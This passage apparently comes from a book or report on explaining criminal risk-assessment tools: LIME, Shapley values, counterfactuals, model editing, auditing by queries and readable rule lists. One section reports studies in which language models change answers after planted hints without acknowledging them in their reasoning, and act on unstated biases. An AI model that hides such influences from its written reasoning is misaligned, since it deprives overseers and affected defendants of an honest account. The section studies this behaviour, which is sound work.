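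Karvonen and Marks could edit only the four open models, because the edit requires access to a model's internal values. An agency that rents a commercial model over the internet could measure the same bias but would have to ask the vendor to fix it.

The two studies differ in too many ways for us to tell why one edit worked and the other barely did. Karvonen and Marks shifted a whole direction in every layer, while Ahsan and Wallace turned off a few entries, mostly in one layer, and the tasks were also different. Karvonen and Marks also cite an earlier edit by Nguyen and Tan that roughly halved racial bias but carried over poorly to differently worded prompts.

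### What a risk tool would have to show

The hiring result is relevant only to tools whose internal values can be edited, such as those that use a neural network to read case files. Even for these tools, several things would need testing.

Nobody can assume in advance which way a model that predicts violence would be biased. The hiring models favoured Black applicants, while the hospital models gave more warnings of belligerence when the researchers increased the value associated with Black patients.

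The hiring study could not measure how the edit affected accuracy because it had no record of who would have done the job well. Its only test of the edit was whether interview rates became equal. A risk tool's scores can be compared with recorded outcomes, so its developers would have to show that edited scores were still well calibrated in each group and check how false positives and false negatives changed.

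Criminal records are also more complicated than the résumés in the experiment, where two versions differed in a name or one extra line. In a criminal record, race may be related to the neighbourhood, the number of arrests and the age at first arrest, all at once. An edit might leave these traces of race in place, or remove information about conduct along with them.

An edit can change the results for many individuals while barely changing the average. Karvonen and Marks report that in tests without bias the edit changed a model's average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. But even if a tool rates 400 of 1,000 defendants high risk both before and after an edit, 60 people, for example, could have moved out of the high-risk group and 60 others into it.

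Even a successful edit would be a different kind of supervision from the clerk's correction of a missed court date. Engineers choose the edit once and apply it to everyone, much as an agency chooses a threshold, and no one checks whether a value is right for a particular defendant.

### Attributions in a model of court cases

Rosen and Culotta, whose court-case network used records of 19,459 proceedings, also applied integrated gradients, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs. It moves the inputs in small steps from baseline values to their real ones and adds up how much each input changes the output along the way.

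In the two-unit network from earlier, a person with none of the three features scores 0.2 and the hypothetical defendant scores 0.7. Integrated gradients attributes 0.15 of the difference to his being under 25, 0.25 to his prior convictions and 0.10 to the missed court date. But correcting the record of the missed court date lowers his score by 0.2, because the score also loses the amount added for the combination of a missed court date and prior convictions. The one-unit network that gives the same scores has the same attributions, so the method cannot show which intermediate values a network contains.

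In Rosen and Culotta's model, the clerk's notes received the largest attribution, about 111, compared with 42 for the current charges and 19 for prior charges. The comparison is rough, because the notes enter the model as 768 numbers and longer inputs tend to get larger totals. A separate test supports the ranking, since retraining without the notes reduced accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, while retraining without age, race and gender reduced it by 0.3.

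Changing one input at a time shifted the predicted probabilities by an average of 0.32 percentage points for the number of prior cases, 0.17 for age and 0.09 for race. The researchers left the clerk's notes unchanged, so any traces of race in them could still affect the predictions. Rosen and Culotta add that they did not compare error rates between groups, so their result does not establish that the model is equally accurate for each group.

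The model was more useful for checking the court. In one domestic abuse case, it gave a 99.5 per cent probability that the court would order the defendant to stay away from the victim, but the record showed no such order. The clerk noted that the court had received no information about the victim. An observer could follow that up without knowing anything about the network's internal values.

### Written reasoning as an intermediate stage

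Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. To a judge, this looks like the ideal intermediate stage, because no one has to interpret a list of numbers. If a model writes that a defendant is high risk because he missed two court dates, his lawyer can check the docket, correct the number if it is wrong, and ask for a new answer.

This works only if the text is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model computed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it, and that how much the answers depended on the text varied widely from task to task. Where the answer barely depends on the text, correcting a false statement in the reasoning would leave the result unchanged.

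In another test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Young reports that Chen and colleagues used this test in 2025 and found that the reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

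Young repeated the test on 12 models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 40 to 90 per cent and was not clearly higher for larger models.

The figures depend heavily on the method used to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young used two. In one, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case. In the other, a keyword search settled the clear cases and three other language models voted on the rest.

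| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and vote |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 36% | 69% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 54% | 97% |
| Hidden data lists this answer | 70% | 60% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79% | 88% |

The row about the professor is the most relevant to a court, since a case file may include a probation officer's opinion that the defendant is dangerous. The reasoning acknowledged such an influence nearly always by one method and only about half the time by the other. Young did not have people label a sample of cases to check which method was more accurate. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 75 per cent, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit.

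A judge who saw only a model's final answer would usually not learn about the hint. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 88 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 29 per cent of their final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but the answers may simply be too short to include most of the reasoning.

The problem also appears without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions and found that the reasoning of models trained to reason at length was more faithful than that of other models, though not entirely faithful.

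Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for unstated influences on decisions about jobs, loans and university places. Their method needs no access to a model's internal values:

1. A language model reads some sample applications and suggests details that might matter, such as religion or formal writing.
2. It writes two versions of each application, one with the detail and one without.
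3. The model under test decides on both versions.
4. The researchers test whether the changed decisions lean in one direction, and whether the reasoning gives the detail as a justification.

Suppose an auditor does this with 1,000 bail files. In 60 of them, the model recommends release only when the file mentions a steady job, and in 30, only when it doesn't. If the job made no difference, the 90 changed decisions should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time.

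Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models and found unstated influences in all of them. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants of a minority religion. When its decision changed, religion appeared in its reasoning only 12 per cent of the time. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it described the debt as a serious obstacle in one and acceptable in the other.

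The effects were small, usually between 2 and 6 points, and the method finds only influences that the first language model suggests. The rewritten applications may also differ in more than the intended detail. A quality check removed 42 per cent of the suggested details for this reason, but some flawed ones probably remained. An unstated influence is not always improper, since a steady job, for example, may be a legitimate reason for release even if the reasoning does not mention it.

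Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that written reasoning can still help people monitor a model even when it is incomplete. A lawyer who reads in the reasoning that a defendant comes from a bad neighbourhood has good grounds to investigate, but if the neighbourhood is not mentioned, it may still have had an effect. However, developers report that the reasoning of their newest models is becoming harder to monitor.

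### Use as evidence in court

An expert witness who relied on a probe alone could tell a court only that a network contains information about race. If turning an internal value up or down changed the score, the expert could also say that the score from this version of the network responds to that value. To say how much race affected a particular defendant's score, the expert would also have to show that the value's label was right for case files, that the change was of a realistic size and that no other values carried the same information. The hospital study could not rule out other such values, even with full access to both models.

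Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing are therefore better suited to investigation than to proof. They may reveal an association nobody thought to look for, such as the one between race and incarceration in the hospital notes. An auditor can then test it by changing the input files.

Paired files are closer to being ready for court. Arcuschin and colleagues gave one model 40 secret biases and their method found 34 of them, so a court would at least have an estimate of how often the method misses a bias. They also planted 40 biases that the model stated openly, and the method correctly excluded all of them. This second test does not show how often the method would report a bias in a model that has none, and opposing counsel would ask about that.

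Rerunning the file with the disputed detail changed, which would have helped Glenn Rodríguez, also works for a language model, but an expert would have to run each version of the file several times because the answers can vary. If the risk band changes with the detail, the other side can repeat the test on the same version of the model, and neither expert has to convince the judge of what an internal value means.

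## Explaining a finished score from outside the model

Rerunning a file with one detail changed shows how that detail affected one score. A defendant with dozens of entries on his report may also want a ranking of the entries that mattered most, or a statement of what would have put him in a lower risk band. Several methods can produce these after the model has calculated its score, and researchers call the results post-hoc explanations. The methods run the model many times but do not require access to its inner workings, which makes them attractive for tools that are secret or too complex to read.

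Proposals for auditing risk tools rely mostly on LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations. The two-unit network from earlier is small enough to work through all three by hand. It gives a score of 0.7 to the hypothetical defendant, who is under 25 and has prior convictions and a missed court date, and 0.2 to a person with none of these features.

### Fitting a simple formula near one case

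Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) for models too complex to describe as a whole. Such a model may still behave simply around a single case. LIME works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the person's record, each with some features switched off.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give the most weight to the copies that are most like the original.
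4. Fit a short linear formula to the scores.

In symbols, with *f* for the model and *g* for the simple formula, LIME chooses the *g* that minimises:

Σ *π*(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*), where *π*(*z*) = e^(−*D*²/*σ*²)

The sum runs over the altered copies *z*. *D* is a copy's distance from the original record, and *σ* sets how quickly the weight *π* falls as that distance grows. Ω penalizes complexity in *g*, for example by limiting its number of features.

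The two-unit network has only eight possible records. If *σ* is very small, only the defendant's own record and the three copies with one feature missing significantly affect the fit. The fitted formula then gives a weight of 0.3 to being under 25, 0.5 to prior convictions and 0.2 to the missed court date. If *σ* is very large, all eight records count equally, and the weights fall to 0.15, 0.25 and 0.10.

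The first formula correctly predicts that removing the missed court date would lower the score by 0.2. But it gives a person with none of the features a score of −0.3, while the network gives 0.2. The second formula comes closer for that person, at 0.075, but gives the defendant 0.575 instead of 0.7. An expert who tells a court that LIME gave prior convictions a weight of 0.25 should therefore also say how wide a neighbourhood the formula covers.

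Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear formula if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing the user the result. A court could require this. They also consider LIME fairly robust to the randomness of the altered copies because of the weighting. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, shows that the fitting involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

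LIME has proved useful to developers. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a model that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. The explanation of one result showed that the model was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, nearly all of them about atheism. Developers could not have seen this problem from the accuracy figure. LIME is also fast. On a laptop, it takes under three seconds to explain one result from a forest of 1,000 trees, about twice as many as Durham's HART has.

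### Dividing a score among the features

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. In a risk tool, a feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the score over all the orders in which someone could add the features. The calculation starts from a reference person and changes the features one at a time to the defendant's. With a reference person who has none of the three features, the network gives these contributions:

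| Order of adding the features | Under 25 | Prior convictions | Missed court date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25, priors, missed date | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Under 25, missed date, priors | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Priors, under 25, missed date | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Priors, missed date, under 25 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Missed date, under 25, priors | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Missed date, priors, under 25 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

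The general formula for feature *j* out of *n* features is:

*φⱼ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* is any set of the other features, and *v*(*S*) is the score the reference person would get with the defendant's values for the features in *S*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*, and the second is the change in the score when *j* is added. RisCanvi has 43 factors, which makes far too many sets to calculate, so software has to estimate the result from a sample.

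The values add up to 0.5, the difference between the defendant's score and the reference person's. They match the integrated gradients values from the previous section, and his prior convictions rank first.

A different reference person might have prior convictions, like the defendant, but neither of the other features. The network also scores this person at 0.2, so the gap to explain is again 0.5. But the defendant's Shapley values are now 0.30 for being under 25, 0.20 for the missed court date and 0 for prior convictions. Prior convictions ranked first in the earlier comparison, and their value has changed even though the model and the defendant are the same.

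Both answers are correct. The first compares him with someone who has a clean record, and the second with an older man who has a record like his. Software based on Shapley values, such as SHAP, the best known, usually averages over a whole file of reference people. Suppose everyone in the file is 25 or over and has never missed court, but some have prior convictions. If half of them do, the defendant's values are 0.225, 0.125 and 0.15, and prior convictions have the smallest value. They have the largest only if fewer than a quarter of the people in the file have prior convictions. A lawyer who hears that a client's record was the main factor should ask whom the expert compared the client with.

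### What would have changed the result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to differ for the result to change, such as "with no missed court date, you would have been rated medium risk". They proposed this alternative partly because formulas like LIME's can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance, even when there is only one variable. Counterfactual explanations do not describe how the model works inside, so a vendor can give one without disclosing a trade secret.

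To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for an altered record *x*′ that is close to the real record *x* but has a score near the desired one, *y*′. It minimises:

*λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′), where *d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*xₖ* − *x*′*ₖ*| ÷ MAD*ₖ*

The first term is the remaining error in the score, and the computer raises *λ* until that error is small enough. The second term is the distance between the records, which divides the change in each feature *k* by the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much people usually differ on that feature.

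The choice of distance measure can change the explanation. Suppose a man would move down a risk band if he were four years older or had one fewer conviction, and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 8 for age and 1 for convictions. Dividing each change by its MAD gives distances of 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 for age and 1 ÷ 1 = 1 for convictions, so the search returns the change in age. Without dividing by the MAD, the distances are 4 and 1, and the search returns the change in convictions. If one of the convictions on his record belongs to someone else with the same name, only the second explanation might lead him to notice.

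Suppose a score of 0.6 or more in the two-unit network counts as high risk. The hypothetical defendant scored 0.7. He would have scored 0.4 if he had been 25 or over, 0.2 without his prior convictions, and 0.5 without the missed court date. Any one of these changes would take him below the threshold, so there are three true explanations, each involving a single entry. If the agency tells him only about his age, the explanation is true, but it gives him no reason to check the missed court date, which was the entry that was wrong.

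Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals for this reason. Real tools may have far more than three. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in a standard set of German credit records with 20 features. Listing them all in a report would be impractical, so somebody has to choose which ones to include.

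The search can also produce impossible answers. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They then searched for changes to each student's data that would have led to an average prediction. With a simple measure of distance, one student with a grade average of 3.7 would have needed an average of −1.6. After they adjusted the measure for how widely each feature varies, the answer became an average of 3.5 and a lower exam score, which is possible.

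In the same experiment, once the researchers restricted race to its two recorded values, the counterfactuals for the Black students in their examples always changed race to white, which is evidence that the network treated those students differently because of their race. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, although the same network had scored them. So a defendant whose counterfactual does not mention race cannot conclude that race had no effect. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistics are likely to be better than individual explanations at uncovering systematic bias.

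### When explanations disagree

Two experts who apply different methods to the same score may report different reasons for it. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

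To measure such disagreement, Krishna and colleagues compared the top features in two explanations. Their simplest measure, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that appear in both lists. Rank agreement is stricter and counts only the shared features that are in the same position. For the defendant, one set of Shapley values ranks prior convictions first and youth second, and the other ranks youth first and the missed court date second. For these top two features, feature agreement is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, and rank agreement is 0 because youth is in a different position in each list.

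Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, on both simple and complex models. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

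Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. LIME with a narrow neighbourhood and Shapley values measure different things about the two-unit network, and both results are correct. Almost all the interviewees said that numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. The disagreement becomes a problem when each expert calls his own number "the importance" of a prior conviction and the judge has to choose between them.

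Explanations can also differ between models that give nearly the same results. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on diabetes data. The two models agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but SHAP explained one shared prediction differently for each. With the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another, even when both models classified the person the same way. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a model with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same type of model trained on random labels. A sensible-looking explanation is therefore not evidence that a model works well.

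*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods one of the aims of training. Agreement might spare a court an argument between experts, but two methods can agree while both omit something important. Training this way would also change the model for the sake of its explanations, so a court would want to know whether the new model predicts as well as the old one.

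### What attributions cannot show

LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are all attribution methods, because they assign each feature a share of the result. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit for those that are complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. A complete method gives shares that add up to the gap between the person's score and the average score of the reference group:

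Σ *φⱼ* = *f*(*x*) − average of *f* over the reference group

When a model adds up separate effects of its features, a linear method gives each feature the share it would have alone. But Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for a reasonably flexible type of model, a person who sees only the shares can do no better than random guessing at how changing a feature would change the score.

An input's share of a score does not show how the score would change if that input changed slightly. Suppose a tool uses only age, the defendant is 20 and the reference person is 40. One version of the tool scores a 20-year-old at 0.7 and lowers the score steadily to 0.3 at age 40. Another also starts at 0.7, but rises to 0.8 at age 22 before falling to 0.3 at 40. Any complete method has to give age a share of 0.4 in both versions, because the share depends only on the difference between the scores at 20 and 40.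 But a defendant one year older would score 0.68 with the first version and 0.75 with the second.

A share of zero also does not mean that a feature had no effect. When the reference person had prior convictions, the defendant's own convictions received a share of 0, yet removing them would lower his score from 0.7 to 0.2. Bilodeau and colleagues found a similar inference in published medical research, in which a team concluded from near-zero Shapley values that some entry criteria for a clinical trial did not affect the measured benefit of the treatment.

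The theorem does not apply to many risk tools. It excludes linear formulas, which most attribution methods describe correctly, and it assumes inputs that take more than a few values, such as age. It therefore largely excludes points tables and regressions with yes-or-no features, but it may cover a neural network that uses exact age or income. The proof also considers the worst case among all the models that could share an attribution, but Bilodeau and colleagues report that the methods can also fail on average, in theory and in tests on eight standard datasets. They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out.

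*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated, but that attributions to groups of features can succeed. In the two-unit network, an explanation could give 0.3 to youth combined with prior convictions and 0.2 to prior convictions combined with the missed court date, which is how the network calculates the score. In a larger model, finding the right groups is hard.

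### Explaining a stand-in

All these methods need to run the model on altered records, which an outside auditor often can't do. These runs may also take a lot of computation. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by default, SHAP runs a model 500 times to explain one prediction and LIME runs it 5,000 times. Auditors therefore sometimes train a substitute model on the inputs and outputs they can collect, and explain the substitute. R Street Institute proposed a similar approach for risk tools, building simpler models to test a complex one for bias.

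Rawal and colleagues tested this approach by repeating an audit of Amazon's product rankings that The Markup, an investigative newsroom, had carried out. They trained five stand-ins, with accuracies between 0.69 and 0.72. For The Markup's own stand-in, SHAP ranked whether the product was an Amazon brand as the most important factor, followed by the product's reviews. SHAP gave different importances for another stand-in of the same type and accuracy. A company audited this way could argue that the findings came from the auditor's choice of stand-in, not from the company's system.

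A criminal court would face the same objection. It would also face the objection that a stand-in model with 70 per cent accuracy is wrong in three cases out of ten, and the defendant's case may be one of them.

Rawal and colleagues propose an alternative that fits a single formula to the recorded inputs and outputs, hiding some features at random during training, to learn how much each feature helps predict the output. It needs no stand-in and no new runs of the real system, so a regulator could use it on a file of past scores. In the Amazon data, it also found that whether Amazon itself sold the product helped predict the output, which the explanations of the stand-ins had missed.

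A feature can help predict a score without being used to calculate it. If a tool uses only prior arrests, and police arrest people more often in one neighbourhood, the neighbourhood will help predict the scores. That correlation may interest a regulator looking for unequal effects, but it does not show a defendant whether the tool used his address.

Rawal and colleagues used several methods to explain a language model's predictions of appeal outcomes in India. They compared the passages of court judgments that each method highlighted with those that law students had marked as important. On a scale like the AUC, their own method scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74, integrated gradients 0.65 and LIME 0.62. They note that these scores measure only agreement with the students' judgement. A model might base its prediction on something no lawyer would mark, such as the name of a court, and a faithful explanation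 should then score badly.

### A test of auditing by queries alone

If an auditor can submit invented records to a tool and see the scores, she can look for faults directly. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, measured how well such queries reveal faults. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or dependency from 25 facts about each patient. They then made 24 flawed copies. Some underestimated the risk for a subgroup, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value, such as a particular age. Most of the flaws were large. The subgroup flaw, for example, would lower a risk of 50 per cent to 27 per cent.

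The auditor was a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could run calculations and query the models but could not look inside them. It audited each of the 32 models three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. A conventional program the researchers wrote for the purpose found every flaw. The comparison favours the program, because they knew what kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. The language model's instructions named the three kinds of problem but did not include the list.

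The language model also reported many problems that were false or trivial. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60 per cent failed the test Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of these were real features of the audited model that were too small to pass, but 15 per cent of the 1,089 described something the researchers could not find. Even when the models were unaltered, 21 of 24 audits listed at least one problem. A defence lawyer given such a list would have to test each item with further queries before raising it in court.

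When Liu and Yang also let the auditor use the weights of two neural networks, its description of the networks' behaviour was hardly more accurate than with queries alone. This matters for trade secrets, because a vendor could let a court's expert query a risk tool without handing over its formula. But the test covered one dataset and one language model, and an improper effect of neighbourhood on a risk score may be much smaller than most of the planted flaws.

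A description of a model can be accurate even if the model is wrong about people. The auditor listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unaltered models. Only 11 per cent of them held for patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of facts.

### Explanations between opposed parties

Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations work in cooperative settings, such as debugging, but fail in adversarial ones, including bail and sentencing decisions. A defendant contesting his detention may use the same explanation method as a developer looking for a bug, but the defendant can't expect the person running it to be on his side.

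They argue that an explanation helps someone contest a decision only if it is true, and that a complicated model's result has many defensible summaries but no single true reason. Whoever provides the explanation chooses the method, its settings, the reference data and often the model itself. An agency or vendor that expects a challenge has no incentive to choose the summary most useful to the other side. Researchers have also shown that explanations can be made deliberately misleading. An explanation can also mislead a defence lawyer without bad faith, as the simplified equation in the COMPAS vendor's guide could have done.

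An examiner would have to query the model to check whether an explanation fits it. Bordt and colleagues point out that she could then test the model directly, for example by comparing its results for different groups, and would no longer need the explanation. With full access to the code and training data, she could confirm that the agency had run its chosen method properly, but not that the method gave the one correct answer.

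A court or legislature could prescribe the explanation method, its settings and the reference group in advance, as a scoring manual prescribes what counts as a pending charge. Bordt and colleagues would object that no setting is uniquely correct and that the vendor would still choose the model. Both points are true, but even a rule that is not uniquely correct can stop an agency from choosing a convenient reference group for each case.

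Counterfactuals are more defensible than attributions because each one is plainly true or false. The agency can choose which to disclose, but a rule could limit that discretion too. For a tool with 43 yes-or-no factors, staff could change each entry in turn, using only 43 reruns, and report every change that moved the person to another band. This would miss results that depend on two entries together, but it would have exposed the hypothetical defendant's wrongly recorded court date. It is also a form of querying, so it supports Bordt and colleagues' argument more than it refutes it.

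This argument is weaker for defendants who have no expert and no way to query the tool, because ignoring the agency's explanation may leave them with nothing. Bordt and colleagues answer that an explanation can be worse than nothing if it makes an arbitrary result look objective. They also admit that researchers do not yet know how many legally relevant properties an examiner can establish through queries.

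### Justification instead of explanation

Some lawyers doubt that technical explanations are the right thing to ask for. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that people affected by a decision need a justification. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the reasons that support it. A judge must give reasons that rest on the facts and the law, but nobody expects her to disclose which neurons fired or what went through her mind during a hearing.

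Górski compares an automated score to the opinion of an expert witness. Polish courts are not bound by such opinions. Judges rarely depart from them, but they cannot justify a ruling merely by noting that an expert reached that conclusion. Górski applies this to banks that use credit scores, and cites research in which lawyers were unsure what to make of the output of LIME and similar methods.

The same comparison applies to a bail hearing. A defence lawyer can find little to argue with in "Prior convictions contributed 0.25 to the score." She has two claims to contest if the explanation is "The defendant missed a hearing in March without an excuse, and reporting to the police would not be enough to secure his attendance." She can answer the first with the hospital record that explains his absence.

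A justification can still leave out what determined the decision. Suppose a judge would have released a defendant rated medium risk, but detains him because a clerical error led the tool to rate him high. She may write sound reasons about his convictions and never mention the score. An appeal court would review those reasons, and nobody would discover that the error had changed the decision. Reasons in a single case also cannot show that a tool makes more errors for one group than for another.

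Górski's position is less radical than his title suggests. He would keep technical explanations and accepts that they can reveal, for example, that a model discriminates by age, but he denies that handing over weights or formulas satisfies the duty to explain a decision. To satisfy that duty, a judge would have to state which entries she relied on and how the score affected her decision. The defendant could then ask staff to correct a wrong entry and rerun the tool, and the judge would have to say whether the new score changed her mind.

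## Risk models that can be read directly

An agency can avoid the difficulties of explaining a black box by choosing a model that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who also worked on the reconstruction of COMPAS, argued that courts and hospitals should use these interpretable models. A person can read and recompute an interpretable model, such as a short points table.

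### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that on data made up of meaningful facts, such as age and number of arrests, simple formulas usually predict about as well as neural networks and random forests, contrary to the common assumption that a model has to be complicated to be accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods her team tried differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by reading the results and correcting the data.

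Rudin also suggests why an accurate simple model should usually exist. Many different models fit a limited set of past cases about equally well, and a large collection of such models probably includes a simple one. She offers this as a theory, and it needs testing on each kind of data.

Rudin also argues that a separate explanation can never be completely faithful. An explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it, and one that matches in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent. This argument is convincing for explanations that imitate the whole model, but not for counterfactuals. A statement such as "With no missed court date, you would have been rated medium risk" can be exactly true without reproducing the rest of the model. Rudin's main objection to counterfactuals is that the smallest change that would alter the result may not be the easiest one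 for the person to make. This matters to a loan applicant choosing between saving more and finding a better job, but less to a defendant who wants to know whether a wrong entry affected his score.

An imitation can also use features that the tool does not. Rudin thinks this misled ProPublica, which modeled COMPAS scores with a formula that included race. She would call such formulas "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

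Rudin's last main premise concerns facts that the tool leaves out. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current offence, which judges are supposed to consider themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know about the omission, which anyone who could read the formula would see. But Rudin also believes that COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it, so in this case disclosure would be enough, without a new model.

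### A points table scored by hand

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points for each of the PSA's three scores, so readers can apply them to a case themselves. The table below uses these points to score the hypothetical defendant's risk of missing court, assuming that he has no pending charge and missed his court date last year.

| Factor | Possible points | Defendant |
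|---|---|---|
| Pending charge at the time of arrest | No 0, yes 1 | 0 |
| Prior conviction | No 0, yes 1 | 1 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | None 0, one 2, two or more 4 | 2 |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | No 0, yes 1 | 0 |
| Total | 0 to 7 | 3 |

A second table converts the total to a scale from 1 to 6:

| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
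| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

His score is 4. If the clerk removes the missed court date, he has 1 point and a score of 2. If he had missed court three years ago instead, he would have 2 points and a score of 3. His lawyer can also see that his age and the seriousness of the new charge do not affect this score, and that a second conviction adds no points after the first.

The table does not show where the points came from. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the developers seem to have used logistic regression and rounded the results to whole numbers. The table also does not give a percentage, so a judge who reads "4" needs local data to know what share of people with that score miss court.

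The entries depend on detailed rules. Under the Arizona Courts scoring manual, staff must use only official records and ignore anything the person says in an interview. A missed hearing counts only if the court responded, for instance by issuing a warrant, and it does not count if the court withdrew the warrant the same day. This exception would not cover the hypothetical defendant if a judge issued a warrant for him and withdrew it the next morning, when the hospital called.

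The same history can also produce different scores in different counties, because some courts treat a case as finished when the defendant pleads guilty and others only at sentencing. If the police arrest the defendant between the plea and sentencing, then under the manual, staff in the first kind of court record a prior conviction and staff in the second record a pending charge. In the PSA's score for new arrests, a misdemeanour conviction adds 1 point and a pending charge adds 3.

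Staff can also make mistakes with a table this simple. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, mention that PSA scores were miscalculated in serious criminal cases, which led to a lawsuit. If the table is published, the defence can at least find such a mistake without the vendor's help.

### Three rules from Florida

Angelino and colleagues wanted to know whether a model even simpler than a points table could predict as well as COMPAS. They used ProPublica's data from Broward County and an algorithm of their own, CORELS, which searches for short lists of rules. A typical result was:

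1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict rearrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

CORELS looks for the rule list with the lowest total, which is the share of wrong predictions plus a small penalty for each rule. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so it discards whole groups of lists that begin with the same rules. Suppose the penalty is 0.005 per rule, and the best list so far has three rules and is wrong about 33 per cent of people. Its total is 0.33 + 0.015 = 0.345. Suppose also that the first two rules of another list misclassify 34 per cent of everyone in the data. Later rules can't undo those mistakes, so every list that begins with these two rules has a total of at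 least 0.34 + 0.01 = 0.35, and the algorithm can discard them all. When no lists are left to check, it has proved that no list built from the available conditions has a lower total on the training data.

The researchers divided the data into ten parts and tested the rule lists on each part after training them on the other nine. On average, the rule lists made correct predictions for 66.5 per cent of people. COMPAS did so for 66.0 per cent, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest. The difference is much smaller than the variation between the ten tests. None of the other methods in the study, including random forests and logistic regression, did better by a statistically significant margin.

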